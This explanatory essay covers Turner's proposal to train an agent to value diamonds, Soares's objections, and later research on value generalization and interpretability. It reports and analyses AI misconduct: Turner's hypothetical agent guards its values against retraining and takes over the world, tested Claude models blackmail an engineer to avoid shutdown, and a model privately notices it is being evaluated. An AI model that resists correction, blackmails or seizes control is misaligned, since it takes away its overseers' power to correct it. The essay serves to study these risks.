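AIXI looks for the plan with the highest predicted reward because its formula tells it to. In Turner's design, reward appears in a different part of the program:

```
def train(agent):
    for situation in CURRICULUM:
        action = agent.act(situation)
        reward = judge(situation, action)
        agent.weights += STEP * reward * gradient(agent, situation, action)
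```

The function `act` doesn't use `reward`. Reward changes the weights after the agent acts, and the weights determine what the agent does next time. Training an agent with reward therefore doesn't guarantee that it will want reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for having descendants, but descendants aren't the only thing people want.

Turner expects the agent to develop only a weak interest in reward. It can value reward only once it has a concept of reward, and he thinks it will already value diamonds by then. A strong enough interest in reward would bring back the delusion box problem, so his proposal depends on the agent learning to value diamonds first.

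The design also requires much less accuracy from `judge`, which only has to be mostly right about things that happen during training, whereas a function that scores every possible plan has to be right about all of them because the planner will search for mistakes. If `judge` mistakenly rewards the agent for being next to a wall, the update slightly strengthens some wall-related habit, and many later updates outweigh it.

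A commenter on the post objected that this is still a reward scheme, so it is fair to look for errors in the reward and behaviour that would exploit them. Turner replied that this kind of training doesn't search intelligently for ever higher rewards. The errors the agent learns to exploit depend on what it happens to try. For example, an agent with a one in 10¹² chance per attempt of stumbling on a way to fool the judge has about a one in a million chance of doing so over a million attempts. AIXI would find the same trick by calculation, without having to try it.

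This protection weakens as the agent becomes able to plan, since a planner can find tricks without trying them. But by then it is supposed to value diamonds and judge its plans accordingly. Turner compares this with someone who values spending time with friends. They could look for an experience that would merely convince them they were with friends, but they don't want to because they can foresee that they would be daydreaming alone. He concedes that an agent may sometimes fool itself by accident, because the plan that looks best out of many is often one it has overestimated.

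### From a reflex to a lasting value

The trainers next make the agent more ambitious. They offer it a choice between two diamonds for certain and a 50% chance of five, which is 2.5 on average, and reward it for taking the gamble. They also set harder and harder tasks, including mazes and simulated games of chess, with a diamond at the end of each.

Turner expects chess to create shards for playing chess and mazes to create shards for solving mazes. He expects the diamond shard to grow the most, because diamonds are present every time the agent gets a reward. As the agent's world model improves, new concepts could replace the diamond concept it learned at the start. Turner thinks the agent will keep the old concept because it already leads to reward, which leaves little for the updates to correct.

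At some point the agent begins to understand its own training. If it still mainly values diamonds, it will want to prevent updates that might weaken that value, just as Hibbard's agent would refuse to change its utility function. It could save copies of its weights and restore them if its values start to drift, or test an update on a copy of itself first. It has some advantages over human researchers here because it can read and edit its own weights and training code.

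In Turner's story, the agent then takes over the world, which removes its competitors and lets it improve itself without hurrying. The last step is to make the shards agree. Suppose one shard makes the agent go look at a nearby diamond, so it misses a brief chance to acquire 100 diamonds elsewhere. It could have acquired the 100 first and looked at the nearby one later, which would have been better by both shards' standards. Turner expects a reflective agent to remove such conflicts one after another until it has a stable utility function that gives diamonds the most weight, and then to make a great many diamonds.

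### Soares's objections and Turner's answers

Soares answered the proposal in October 2022. He praised it for being concrete, but doubted almost every step.

His first objection was that training on diamonds produces a simple robot that steers towards diamonds, not a general intelligence. To make it think, the trainers have to put it in situations that demand thought, and the rewards then also strengthen goals that have little to do with diamond, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner replied that his curriculum already contains demanding tasks. He added that the network starts with many skills learned from people, and that reward could teach it when to use each one, perhaps well enough to surpass those people. He agreed that other goals would appear but didn't mind, since he never wanted a pure diamond maximizer.

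Soares also expected the agent to learn goals similar to the intended one, such as valuing glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds rather than there being more of them. The training literally rewards being near diamonds. Turner asked why the agent would learn these goals *instead of* valuing diamond, rather than *in addition to* it. He called this one of his main worries, but thought fairly simple changes to the training would probably fix it.

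An agent that makes and keeps diamonds might get by with a few such extras. They become dangerous when the agent combines everything it values and optimizes the result. Say that it gives diamond a weight of 0.7 and glitter a weight of 0.3, and that it can make glass beads, which have only glitter, three times as fast as diamonds. (To keep the numbers simple, the 0.7 includes whatever a diamond earns by glittering.) How the agent combines the two values makes all the difference:

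| How the agent combines its values | Time spent on diamonds | Diamonds, compared with a maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| It adds up the weighted amounts and picks the highest total (0.7 per hour for diamonds, 0.9 for beads) | 0% | None |
| It divides its time according to the weights | 70% | 70% |

Soares's third objection is about this step. He argued that the result of reflection depends heavily on how the agent resolves its internal conflicts, and that the strongest value at the start need not win. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking their opponents and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet decide on reflection that the unease was right. People also care about others mostly when those people are in front of them. Many who could never kill a hundred thousand people one at a time could drop a bomb that killed as many. Reflection might lead them to care more about distant people or less about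 nearby ones.

Turner answered that an agent that chooses mainly by how many diamonds will result won't adopt a utility function that leads to none. In the example, it would foresee the glass beads and refuse to add up its values that way. He expected shards to share resources where possible, so one kind of comet might go to diamonds and another to staples. The pleasure of mocking opponents is different because it conflicts directly with the person's other values.

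This is a good reply to the claim that the agent would knowingly give up on diamond. It is weaker if the diamond shard doesn't dominate the agent's decisions when the agent starts to reflect, and Turner agreed that the subject needs a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions. One commenter thought that the values most closely tied to planning, such as curiosity or a desire for power, would have the advantage because they would guide the reflection. The agent might then treat its desire for diamond the way a person treats a craving for ice cream, taking it into account but not regarding it as one of its principles.

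Other commenters argued over whether human history supports either side. Evolution gave people a mixture of desires that used to lead to children, and most people still have children despite knowing about contraception. But families tend to be smaller where people are richer and better educated, and a population that stays below replacement eventually dies out. The example suggests that a trained goal can survive as an agent comes to understand much more, though it may weaken.

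Soares added that even if an agent had some interest in diamond, no one would learn from it how to aim an idealized agent at a target, which was the purpose of the original problem.

### Do trained values carry over?

Turner and Soares were both predicting how training would turn out. Researchers have since tested parts of the question on language models, which first learn to predict text and are then trained in how to behave. Like the diamond proposal, these experiments try to give a network a lasting motive through training, but the motive concerns good conduct.

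Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked at the AI company Anthropic with its Claude models. They placed the models in fictional dilemmas with a tempting but unethical way out, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases, averaged over three kinds of dilemma. They then trained it further on different sets of examples:

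| Further training | Amount of text | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The AI resists temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more careful ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with careful reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

(A token is a word or part of a word.)

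The top two rows suggest that demonstrations aren't enough. Every example in the second row shows an AI doing the right thing in a situation very like the test, yet the rate fell by only about a third. The last row is more encouraging for Turner. Its examples only show an AI advising a user who faces a dilemma, but training on them changed what the AI did when it faced a dilemma itself.

The quality of the reasons also mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which a model rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate rose to 19%. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated audit than the models trained on dilemmas resembling the test. A diamond agent that passed every test with sapphires and chairs might likewise have learned little beyond those tests.

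The team also tried training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories of AIs behaving well, none of them aimed at the test. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one comparison. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Turner's agent needs something similar, because its interest in diamonds has to survive years of chess and mazes. But the later training in these experiments was also meant to make the model less harmful, so it had the same aim as the earlier training. Chess would have no particular tendency to strengthen or weaken an interest in diamonds, and some tasks might weaken it.

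The documents a model has been trained on also affect what it learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing a specification, a description of how a model should behave. Two models could then go through identical further training and end up with different values, depending on which specification their documents had discussed. By analogy, a robot rewarded for a thousand walks towards diamonds might come to value diamonds, or expensive things in general, depending on which explanation of why people want diamonds it had been trained on. Trainers can use this to influence the agent's goal, but it also means that the rewards alone don't determine that goal.

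The trained values seem to depend on context, as Turner's shards do. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns more generally that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The advice examples could still have succeeded, since some kinds of training can carry over well while many others don't. A diamond agent would have to carry its value into a situation that no training could include, in which it controls most of the matter within reach.

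### Looking for the concept inside the network

Turner wants to check early in training that the agent has formed the right concept and that its decisions depend on that concept. This requires reading a network's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while producing an output.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first copy turns an activation into a written description, and the second reconstructs the activation from that description alone. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the more the training reinforces what both copies did. Across three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training and could reveal, for example, a user's occupation that the model had inferred from context. In checks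 on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they also revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

With such a tool, a researcher could watch the robot approach a stone and see whether the description mentions diamond or only something bright. But the training doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. A description scores well if it helps the second copy recover the numbers, and a private code could do that just as well as plain English. The researchers therefore confirmed their main examples by independent methods.

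A simpler approach is to restrict how concepts can be read out. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version of a method that reads concepts from a network's intermediate layers using one linear map per layer. To produce each map, the method calculates how small changes in the activations would affect the model's later processing, averages this over many positions in a text, and discards groups of activations that give poor results. Finding a concept with such a simple map is better evidence that the network represents it than finding it with the complicated maps that Sutter and colleagues studied.

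Detecting a concept inside an agent doesn't establish that the agent acts on it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) comes closer to testing this with individual neurons, chosen by what activates them and what they add to the model's output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Artificially adding a neuron's contribution steered the model's behaviour about as well as methods that need training.

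In one case study, they compared neurons before and after further training that gave models hidden behaviours, and found that the training reused functions the neurons already had. Turner expects reward to work in the same way, by connecting an existing concept of diamond to the robot's decisions. However, this evidence comes from language models with fairly specific trained behaviours, not from an agent that has learned to run factories.

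But they also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. If the same is true of motives, an agent might still have a taste for glitter after a few thousand penalties seem to have removed it.

These tools fall far short of fully explaining how a network works. Lindsey says Anthropic's interpretability team found that aim difficult and has shifted towards research that can help with safety within about 18 months. Translating activations into text has gone better, and Anthropic already uses such tools in monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar shift at Google DeepMind.

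An imperfect check early in training might be enough for Turner, but it wouldn't be enough for someone who still wants to write `diamond_in`. The tools can indicate that a network is representing diamond, but not how much diamond its world model contains. A network also represents diamond when it plans to print a photograph of one.

### New physics and unlimited computing power

None of these experiments has a model revise its theory of matter while pursuing a goal. Claude learned about diamonds, carbon and protons from the same human writing, so its concept of diamond already fits the physics it knows. Its success in a fictional office doesn't show what it would do if it discovered that protons aren't what physicists thought. Even if researchers can read its concept of diamond today, a different concept may guide its decisions after such a discovery.

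Turner lists a version of this among his open questions. An agent that has learned to value being near diamonds may think of itself as a robot and then discover that it is a program running on many servers. It would have to work out what "near" means for something without a single location, and he doesn't say how.

A commenter on Soares's reply thought that language models make this part easy. Such a model contains the hardness of diamond, its price, its crystal structure, the half-life of carbon-14 and thousands of related facts. Any other accurate model of the world would have to contain the same relationships, so there should be only one good way to match the two, and that match would identify diamond. This applies de Blanc's idea to far more relationships than there are in a corridor of four squares, which makes ties much less likely. It should work well when the new physics agrees with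 the old in familiar conditions, as quantum theory does for everyday objects. It does not resolve cases in which facts that used to hold together no longer do, and the commenter acknowledged that the agent would still have to be trained to want what the match identifies.

Unlimited computing power may make Turner's method less reliable. The method requires the diamond shard to form before the agent understands its training, and then to persist. The commenter who had objected to the reward scheme suspected that this effect of early training fades in very large networks. Each update changes a large network's weights only slightly, so the network may end up keeping every explanation that fits the data instead of building on the first one that worked. Larger networks usually also get more data, however, which might restore the effect. To the commenter, it also seemed too good to be true that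 training would fall short of ideal learning in exactly the ways alignment needs. Turner replied that this was no reason for the method to fail, and that effective learning methods may well have such helpful properties, especially if people have them for the same reason.

A programmer with a hypercomputer could run the training exactly as described, but this would leave most of the computing power unused. The programmer might be tempted instead to try every possible setting of the weights and keep the one that earns the most reward across the whole curriculum. That search has no early or late stages, so a diamond shard could not form first. The search would also find any way of fooling the judge, even one that a robot learning by trial and error would almost certainly miss.

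## What it shows that nobody can write the program

A programmer can fail at a task because the computer is too slow or because the programmer doesn't know what to tell it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagined a computer the size of Jupiter, which they didn't expect anyone to build, to set aside the first problem and study the second. This method is called unbounded analysis, the study of programs that would need an impossible amount of computing power. Both men defended it with the history of computer chess.

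### From Poe to Deep Blue

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe published an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a machine that appeared to play chess. He argued correctly that somebody was hiding inside it, but one of his reasons was that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculating machine like Charles Babbage's follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no move in chess has to follow from any other, because the opponent is free to choose.

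In a talk at Stanford University, published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky called this stunningly sophisticated for the 19th century. Poe had even found the hard part of the problem, which is the number of possible replies. He lacked a way for a fixed procedure to cope with a free opponent. The mathematician Claude Shannon described one in 1950, in the first paper on computer chess. As a program, it might look like this:

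```
def value(position, my_turn):
    if finished(position):
        return result(position)          # 1 win, 0 draw, -1 loss
    values = [value(p, not my_turn) for p in next_positions(position)]
    return max(values) if my_turn else min(values)
```

The function works backwards from the end of the game. It assumes that the program will choose whatever is best for itself and that the opponent will choose whatever is worst for the program. Suppose the game is nearly over and the program has two moves left to consider:

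| Program's move | If the opponent plays left | If the opponent plays right | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Win (1) | Loss (−1) | −1 |
| B | Draw (0) | Draw (0) | 0 |

The program plays B. It doesn't have to predict what the opponent will do, so the opponent's freedom is no obstacle.

Everything the code refers to comes from the rules of chess. The search also ends, because a game is a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. But it would take far too long, because with 30 legal moves at each of 80 turns, there are about 10¹¹⁸ lines of play.

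Shannon went on to discuss practical shortcuts, such as looking only a few moves ahead and judging the position by counting pieces. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later, in 1997. Programmers needed several new ideas first, including alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that can't affect the choice. In the example, a program that already knows B guarantees a draw can drop A as soon as it finds one losing reply, without checking the others. This idea makes sense only to someone who already thinks of chess as a tree of moves and replies.

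### Problems that brute force can't solve yet

In 2015, Soares, writing for MIRI, divided the open problems of AI by whether anyone knew how to solve them by brute force. He counted computer vision and language among the problems that people could solve this way in principle, because success can be scored and a program can search for high scores. He noted that deep learning is a powerful tool for such problems. He put making diamond among the problems that nobody knew how to solve even by brute force, and MIRI chose to work on those.

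Yudkowsky said that when we know how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power, we "merely" need faster algorithms, but when we don't, we are confused and in some sense don't understand the meaning of our own terms. Soares said, more cautiously, that we are probably missing some important conceptual tools.

He supported this with cases in which theory came first. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church worked out what computers could do before anyone had built a general-purpose one. Mathematicians ran into paradoxes about probability for centuries until Andrey Kolmogorov gave it a formal basis. Shane Legg worked with Hutter on the theory behind AIXI, and the founders of DeepMind named the completion of Legg's thesis as one of four signs that the time was right to start work on general AI.

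These cases show that a theory can be developed early and later prove useful. But Soares picked them knowing how they ended, so they don't show how often engineers succeed without a theory. He conceded that researchers could probably have made a lot of progress on neural networks without a formal understanding of probability.

### The test that nobody can write

A hypercomputer makes it easy to find a program, provided that someone can say which programs are acceptable:

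```
def find_program(test):
    for program in PROGRAMS:      # every program up to some enormous length
        if test(program):
            return program
```

For chess, `test` can run a candidate against every possible series of opposing moves and check that it never does worse than Shannon's procedure guarantees. For a theorem, the same loop can go through all possible proofs, since checking a proof is mechanical. In both cases the programmer doesn't need any idea of what the answer will look like.

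So if nobody can write a diamond maximizer for a hypercomputer, nobody can write `test` for one. The test has to be a calculation, because if we built each candidate to see what it does, an early failure could use up all the carbon. Simulating each candidate requires the true laws of physics and a way of counting diamond in them, as does the proposal to simulate every design.

Confusion is only one of several reasons someone might be unable to write a test. Poe was missing a concept, but people can also be missing a fact. Everyone understands what a combination is, but nobody can write a program that calculates the combination of a particular safe from nothing, on any computer. People also can't write a program that correctly determines when a hill is high enough to be a mountain, because they have never settled where to draw the line.

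The diamond task involves missing facts, missing decisions and, apparently, a missing concept. The missing facts are about undiscovered physics, and an agent with its own laboratories could discover them. The missing decisions are about cases like carbon-14, where either answer would do. Even with these facts and decisions, the programmer would still have to define when a program's memory represents diamond. That looks like a missing concept, so Yudkowsky's conclusion seems right here. But establishing this required examining the task, because the failure of unlimited computing power was not enough by itself.

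### Getting something without specifying it

Training doesn't need a complete test. Suppose objects differ in 20 yes-or-no features, so that there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, kinds of object. A trainer labels 1,000 of these kinds as things to approach or avoid. The other 1,047,576 kinds have no label, so 2 to the power 1,047,576 different rules agree with every label. Which of these rules the training produces depends mostly on the learning method's own tendencies, such as a preference for simple rules.

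Sometimes these tendencies lead to the rule the trainer had in mind. Nobody can write down what makes a picture a picture of a cat, but networks trained on labelled photographs recognize cats they have never seen. In the discussion under Soares's post on MIRI's approach, the commenter Jacob Cannell gave the example of children, who acquire adult values as they grow up even though DNA doesn't have room for those values and an infant without a model of the world could do nothing with them.

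Someone might therefore get a diamond maximizer, or something close to it, without being able to specify one. Turner's proposal to train an agent on diamonds depends on this possibility. But a trainer who could not write `test` would have no complete check that the training had worked.

Soares described a case where a partial test was misleading. In 2002 the researchers Bird and Layzell used simulated evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One evolved circuit had no capacitors, which human designers consider essential. Instead, it used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. It passed the test because it oscillated in that laboratory, but it would have stopped working if someone had moved the computer. To predict this, an engineer would have needed to understand the circuit, not just know its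 score.

If training ever did produce a diamond maximizer reliably, and someone could explain why, the training program would itself refute the claim of 2015.

### Where unbounded analysis goes wrong

Yudkowsky also assumes unlimited power because it makes proposals precise enough to refute. He gave the example of Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher who had suggested that an AI should try to compress the data it receives as much as possible, since science and art both do this. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could build a device that encrypts a stream of bits and later reveals the key.

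Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros. The result looks random, so the AI needs about a million bits to store it. Once the AI has the key, it can store the key and the decryption program instead, which takes only a few thousand bits. It has improved its compression by nearly a million bits but learned nothing about the world. Nobody could have made this objection so exactly if Schmidhuber had only said that the AI should be curious.

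The disadvantage is that nobody can run the programs, so readers have to find the mistakes. Sometimes this is easy, as when a reader noticed that the first definition of diamond described graphite. But work that looks precise can also fail to address the intended problem, and this commonly happens in two ways.

#### Leaving out the hard part

With unlimited computing power, an agent that rewrites its own code seems to have an easy way to ensure that its new version pursues the same goal. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a program that plays tic-tac-toe. Before switching to new code, the program simulates how the new code would respond to every possible move and checks that it always plays perfectly. The players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 different orders, so the check is quick.

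Yudkowsky called this cheating. An agent that works through everything its successor could do must have far more computing power than the successor needs, but the rewrite was meant to produce a more capable agent. The old version also judges the new one by its own idea of perfect play, so it could never approve an improvement that it didn't already understand.

He recommended stating what the solution left out and making it a new requirement. In this case, the requirement is that the agent be able to trust a successor whose exact actions it can't predict. Similarly, people can be confident that a chess program will win even though they can't predict which move it will make.

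MIRI's researchers then looked at agents that approve a successor only after proving it is safe, and found a different obstacle, which the simple solution had hidden. Such an agent had trouble trusting a successor that used mathematics as powerful as its own. The difficulty is related to Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent mathematical system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

#### Hiding it in an undefined term

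Someone who wants AIXI to stop dropping anvils on its own computer could write the value of an action *a* as

$$\text{value}(a)=E[\text{reward}\mid a]+R(a)$$

where *R*(*a*) stands for the value of everything that the action does to the agent's own hardware. This looks like progress because the formula now mentions the damage. But nobody has explained how to calculate *R*, so a programmer who tried to write the code would get stuck there.

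A theory of chess from Poe's time could have made the same mistake by telling the player to choose the move with the greatest "ideal goodness". The two-line diamond program makes it too, in the terms `expected` and `diamond`. One warning sign of this mistake is that the paper is very easy to write and the problem seems no clearer afterwards.

### Does unlimited power create the difficulty?

Cannell's more basic objection was that the method came from an older kind of computer science that looks for exact solutions. He compared modern AI to computer graphics, where everything is an approximation and a good system combines many special methods. Programmers in such fields find new techniques by intuition and judge them by experiment.

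Cannell suggested that vast computing power could even make the problem harder. A programmer who has it is tempted to predict the world far into the future and then define a utility function over all the possible futures, whose number grows exponentially. With ten possible developments at each step, there are 10²⁰ futures after 20 steps. Cannell would start with a small model and let the model and the values grow together, as they do in children.

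Soares replied that he wasn't looking for exact solutions. Even AIXI only makes good guesses about its environment, and he strongly expected the answer to his question about world models to involve a lot of statistics. He also didn't see how more computing power could make anything harder, since the programmer can always leave it unused.

Cannell explained that he meant the difficulty of finding the right algorithm. Suppose somebody wants to simulate an infinite universe. A programmer with unlimited computing power in mind might try to calculate all of it, but the better method, which some video games use, calculates only what the player can see. The amount of computation then doesn't depend on the size of the universe, and thinking about unlimited power would have led the programmer away from this idea.

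Another commenter pointed out that "approximate" doesn't mean "without theory", since computer scientists have proved a great deal about approximate algorithms. Cannell's side also has theoretical support from Aaronson (2011), whose *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* argued that the time and memory a computation needs can matter to philosophical questions, including the problem of induction.

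A limit on computation might help `diamond_in`, for example. Putnam's method of finding any machine in a rock needs a separate label for every moment, and a rule that allowed only translations requiring little computation could exclude the more elaborate versions of this method. The limit would not help with the tray, where reading off the number of empty slots takes no more computation than reading off the number of diamonds.

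#### When is a problem easier?

In *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, Wentworth (writing as johnswentworth, 2020) made Soares's reply more precise. The assumption of unlimited computing power removes a constraint, so any solution to the ordinary problem also solves the unlimited one, and the unlimited problem can't be harder. If it seems harder, someone has made a mistake, such as thinking that a solution must use AIXI's simplicity prior just because it can.

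A commenter, John Maxwell, asked about failures that appear only with unlimited data and computing, such as impostors in the simplicity prior. Wentworth agreed that a problem with one algorithm that uses unlimited resources doesn't show that the task itself is hard. The task is a good candidate for a hard problem only if nobody knows any way to do it, even with those resources.

This is correct, but the diamond task also requires as much diamond as possible, and a programmer who leaves computing power unused will probably get a weaker agent and less diamond. The definition of diamond therefore has to withstand the strongest possible search for something that fits it but is easier to make than diamond. A weaker definition might be enough for a machine that only has to make a lot of diamond.

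Some of the obstacles to a diamond maximizer may therefore come from assuming unlimited computing power. One example is a hypothesis that contains a whole civilization, which no ordinary computer could run. But the tray problem would remain even with limited power, since a laptop can run all three of its programs.

#### One true model

Kaj Sotala, another commenter on Soares's post, thought that assuming unlimited computing power misdirects attention. AIXI can derive everything from the lowest level of its model, so it makes sense to ask what happens when that level turns out not to contain carbon atoms. A real system has to switch between several models, as an engineer does. In Sotala's view, such a system has no single true model, so it can't lose its goal by discovering that the true model is different.

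He asked instead how designers can make sure that the system connects the right arrangement of particles in its detailed model with "carbon" in its everyday model, and keeps using that concept to judge outcomes. He expected AI researchers to solve this during their ordinary work, because any capable system would need such connections.

Sotala's question is still a form of ontology identification, but it makes the problem look more manageable. An agent that plans a factory in terms of presses and crystals, and checks the details in terms of nuclei, will fail if the two descriptions don't match, so it has a practical reason, which AIXI lacks, to keep them connected.

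This reason applies only to distinctions that matter for what the agent does. For example, cubic boron nitride is a very hard crystal that contains no carbon, and manufacturers use it in cutting tools much as they use diamond. An agent that makes tools could do well with one concept for both, and its work would give it no reason to separate them even if its designers cared only about diamond.

Cannell suspected that maximizing diamond was as hard as making AI friendly. He argued that diamond is a pattern in somebody's mind and depends on that person's model of the world. A programmer would therefore have to transfer much of that model into the machine, and after doing that work might as well give it a better goal.

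### The programmer from the future

Soares thought that even without exact answers, researchers could find something better than complicated rules of thumb. He pointed to the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from databases of facts with many improvised rules. Their builders could have said that the world is too messy for theory. Then Judea Pearl and others developed probabilistic graphical models, such as dynamic Bayesian networks, which made a whole class of improvised methods obsolete. Soares thought that AI was still missing other tools as important as these.

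A graphical model can avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of being faulty, and a high temperature reading is four times as likely if the machine is faulty as if it isn't. Two displays show a high temperature, but both get it from the same thermometer. A rule that treats each display as separate evidence multiplies the 1 to 9 odds of a fault by four twice, which gives 16 to 9, or a 64% chance. A graphical model represents both displays as depending on one thermometer, so it multiplies only once, which gives 4 to 9, or about 31%.

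Cannell agreed that graphical models were a key advance in theory, but said they had quickly taken over only a few practical fields, such as medical diagnosis. Improvised systems had continued to dominate robotics, vision and speech recognition for decades, and neural networks were the first method to replace them almost everywhere.

Soares then asked Cannell to imagine a programmer from the future who knows how to build a general AI. He expected this programmer to explain how to set up the system and then show how it builds its descriptions of the universe, for example how it discovers general relativity. He wasn't sure whether Cannell thought the programmer would instead say, "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". Cannell predicted that the system would consist of neural networks, many of them like parts of a brain, but that programmers would have "pretty detailed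 knowledge of what the circuits are doing".

The answer that Soares suggested might be Cannell's view has turned out to be the most accurate. The most capable AI systems are large neural networks, so Cannell was right about the method. But he was too optimistic about how well people would understand the result. Developers can explain how they train a network, but they can't fully explain how the trained network models the world.

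Few people in the discussion expected this. One participant wrote that only one badly informed person on Reddit sincerely believed deep neural networks were about to lead to self-improving superintelligence. Ten years later, another reader called the comment "deeply ironic".

The two parts of Soares's claim about missing tools have fared differently. The first was that programmers lacked the tools to make a machine build models of the world at several levels. Training has since given machines much of this ability without the theory he expected. MIRI (2024) said in its January strategy update that OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had made some of its staff think it more plausible that dangerous general AI would need few or no further advances in algorithms.

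He also thought that programmers couldn't inspect such models well enough to define a goal in terms of something in them, and this is still largely true. The outcome also fits his division of problems. Predicting text has a score, so brute force could always have done it in principle, but the score doesn't specify which part of the network the goal should refer to. He did not foresee how much ability would come from getting better at predicting text.

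People still disagree about whether this makes alignment easier or harder. In comments on a fundraising post by MIRI (2025), one critic quoted a review by Clara Collier, who argued that today's systems learn from human writing and so absorb human values and ways of thinking. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee speaking for himself, replied that Yudkowsky had expected serious difficulty even if designers understood every part of the machine. Sabien saw less reason for hope with systems that are "grown rather than crafted".

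### What MIRI has said since 2024

MIRI has largely stopped working on problems of this kind. From 2013 it focused mainly on Agent Foundations, the mathematical study of ideal agents, and the diamond problem dates from that period. In 2017 it moved to more practical engineering research, but in 2020 Soares wrote that this work had "largely failed". In its January 2024 update, MIRI ranked policy and communications above research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

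The Agent Foundations team left that June to continue independently. MIRI explained in its announcement that rapid progress in AI had made Soares and Yudkowsky increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results soon enough. A staff member commented that they were glad the work existed, but that the leadership no longer had enough hope in it to support it. In December, MIRI (2024) wrote that its own research and the wider field's had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

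The reason given in all these statements is lack of time. MIRI did not say that assuming unlimited computing power had been a mistake, or that anyone had solved the problems it had found that way. According to a footnote in the January update, Soares and Yudkowsky believed that humanity should not attempt to align AI at its present level of intelligence, but should first find ways to make people smarter and leave the problem to those smarter people.

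A commenter on that update thought MIRI was giving up too early. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. The commenter argued that a field can look stuck for a long time and then change quickly when someone drops a wrong assumption. For example, physicists in the late 19th century spent decades looking for the ether, a substance they believed light travelled through, until Albert Einstein showed that they didn't need it. This argument is a fair reply to the claim that the problem is hopeless, but it gives no reason to expect the change before powerful AI arrives.

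By the end of 2025, MIRI (2025) described itself as having two teams, one for communications and one for governance. Its recent posts are about AI policy, fundraising and a new AI news channel. Sabien still considers the Agent Foundations team a clear success for its time and says many of the team's ideas have become basic to discussions of agency.

Some of the mathematical work has moved elsewhere. In a mid-year update, the Israeli organization ALTER (2024) reported that its sister project in the United States, which supports safety research based on learning theory, had hired Alex Appel. Appel co-wrote with Vanessa Kosoy the theory that defines a diamond maximizer's goal by the computations the universe runs.
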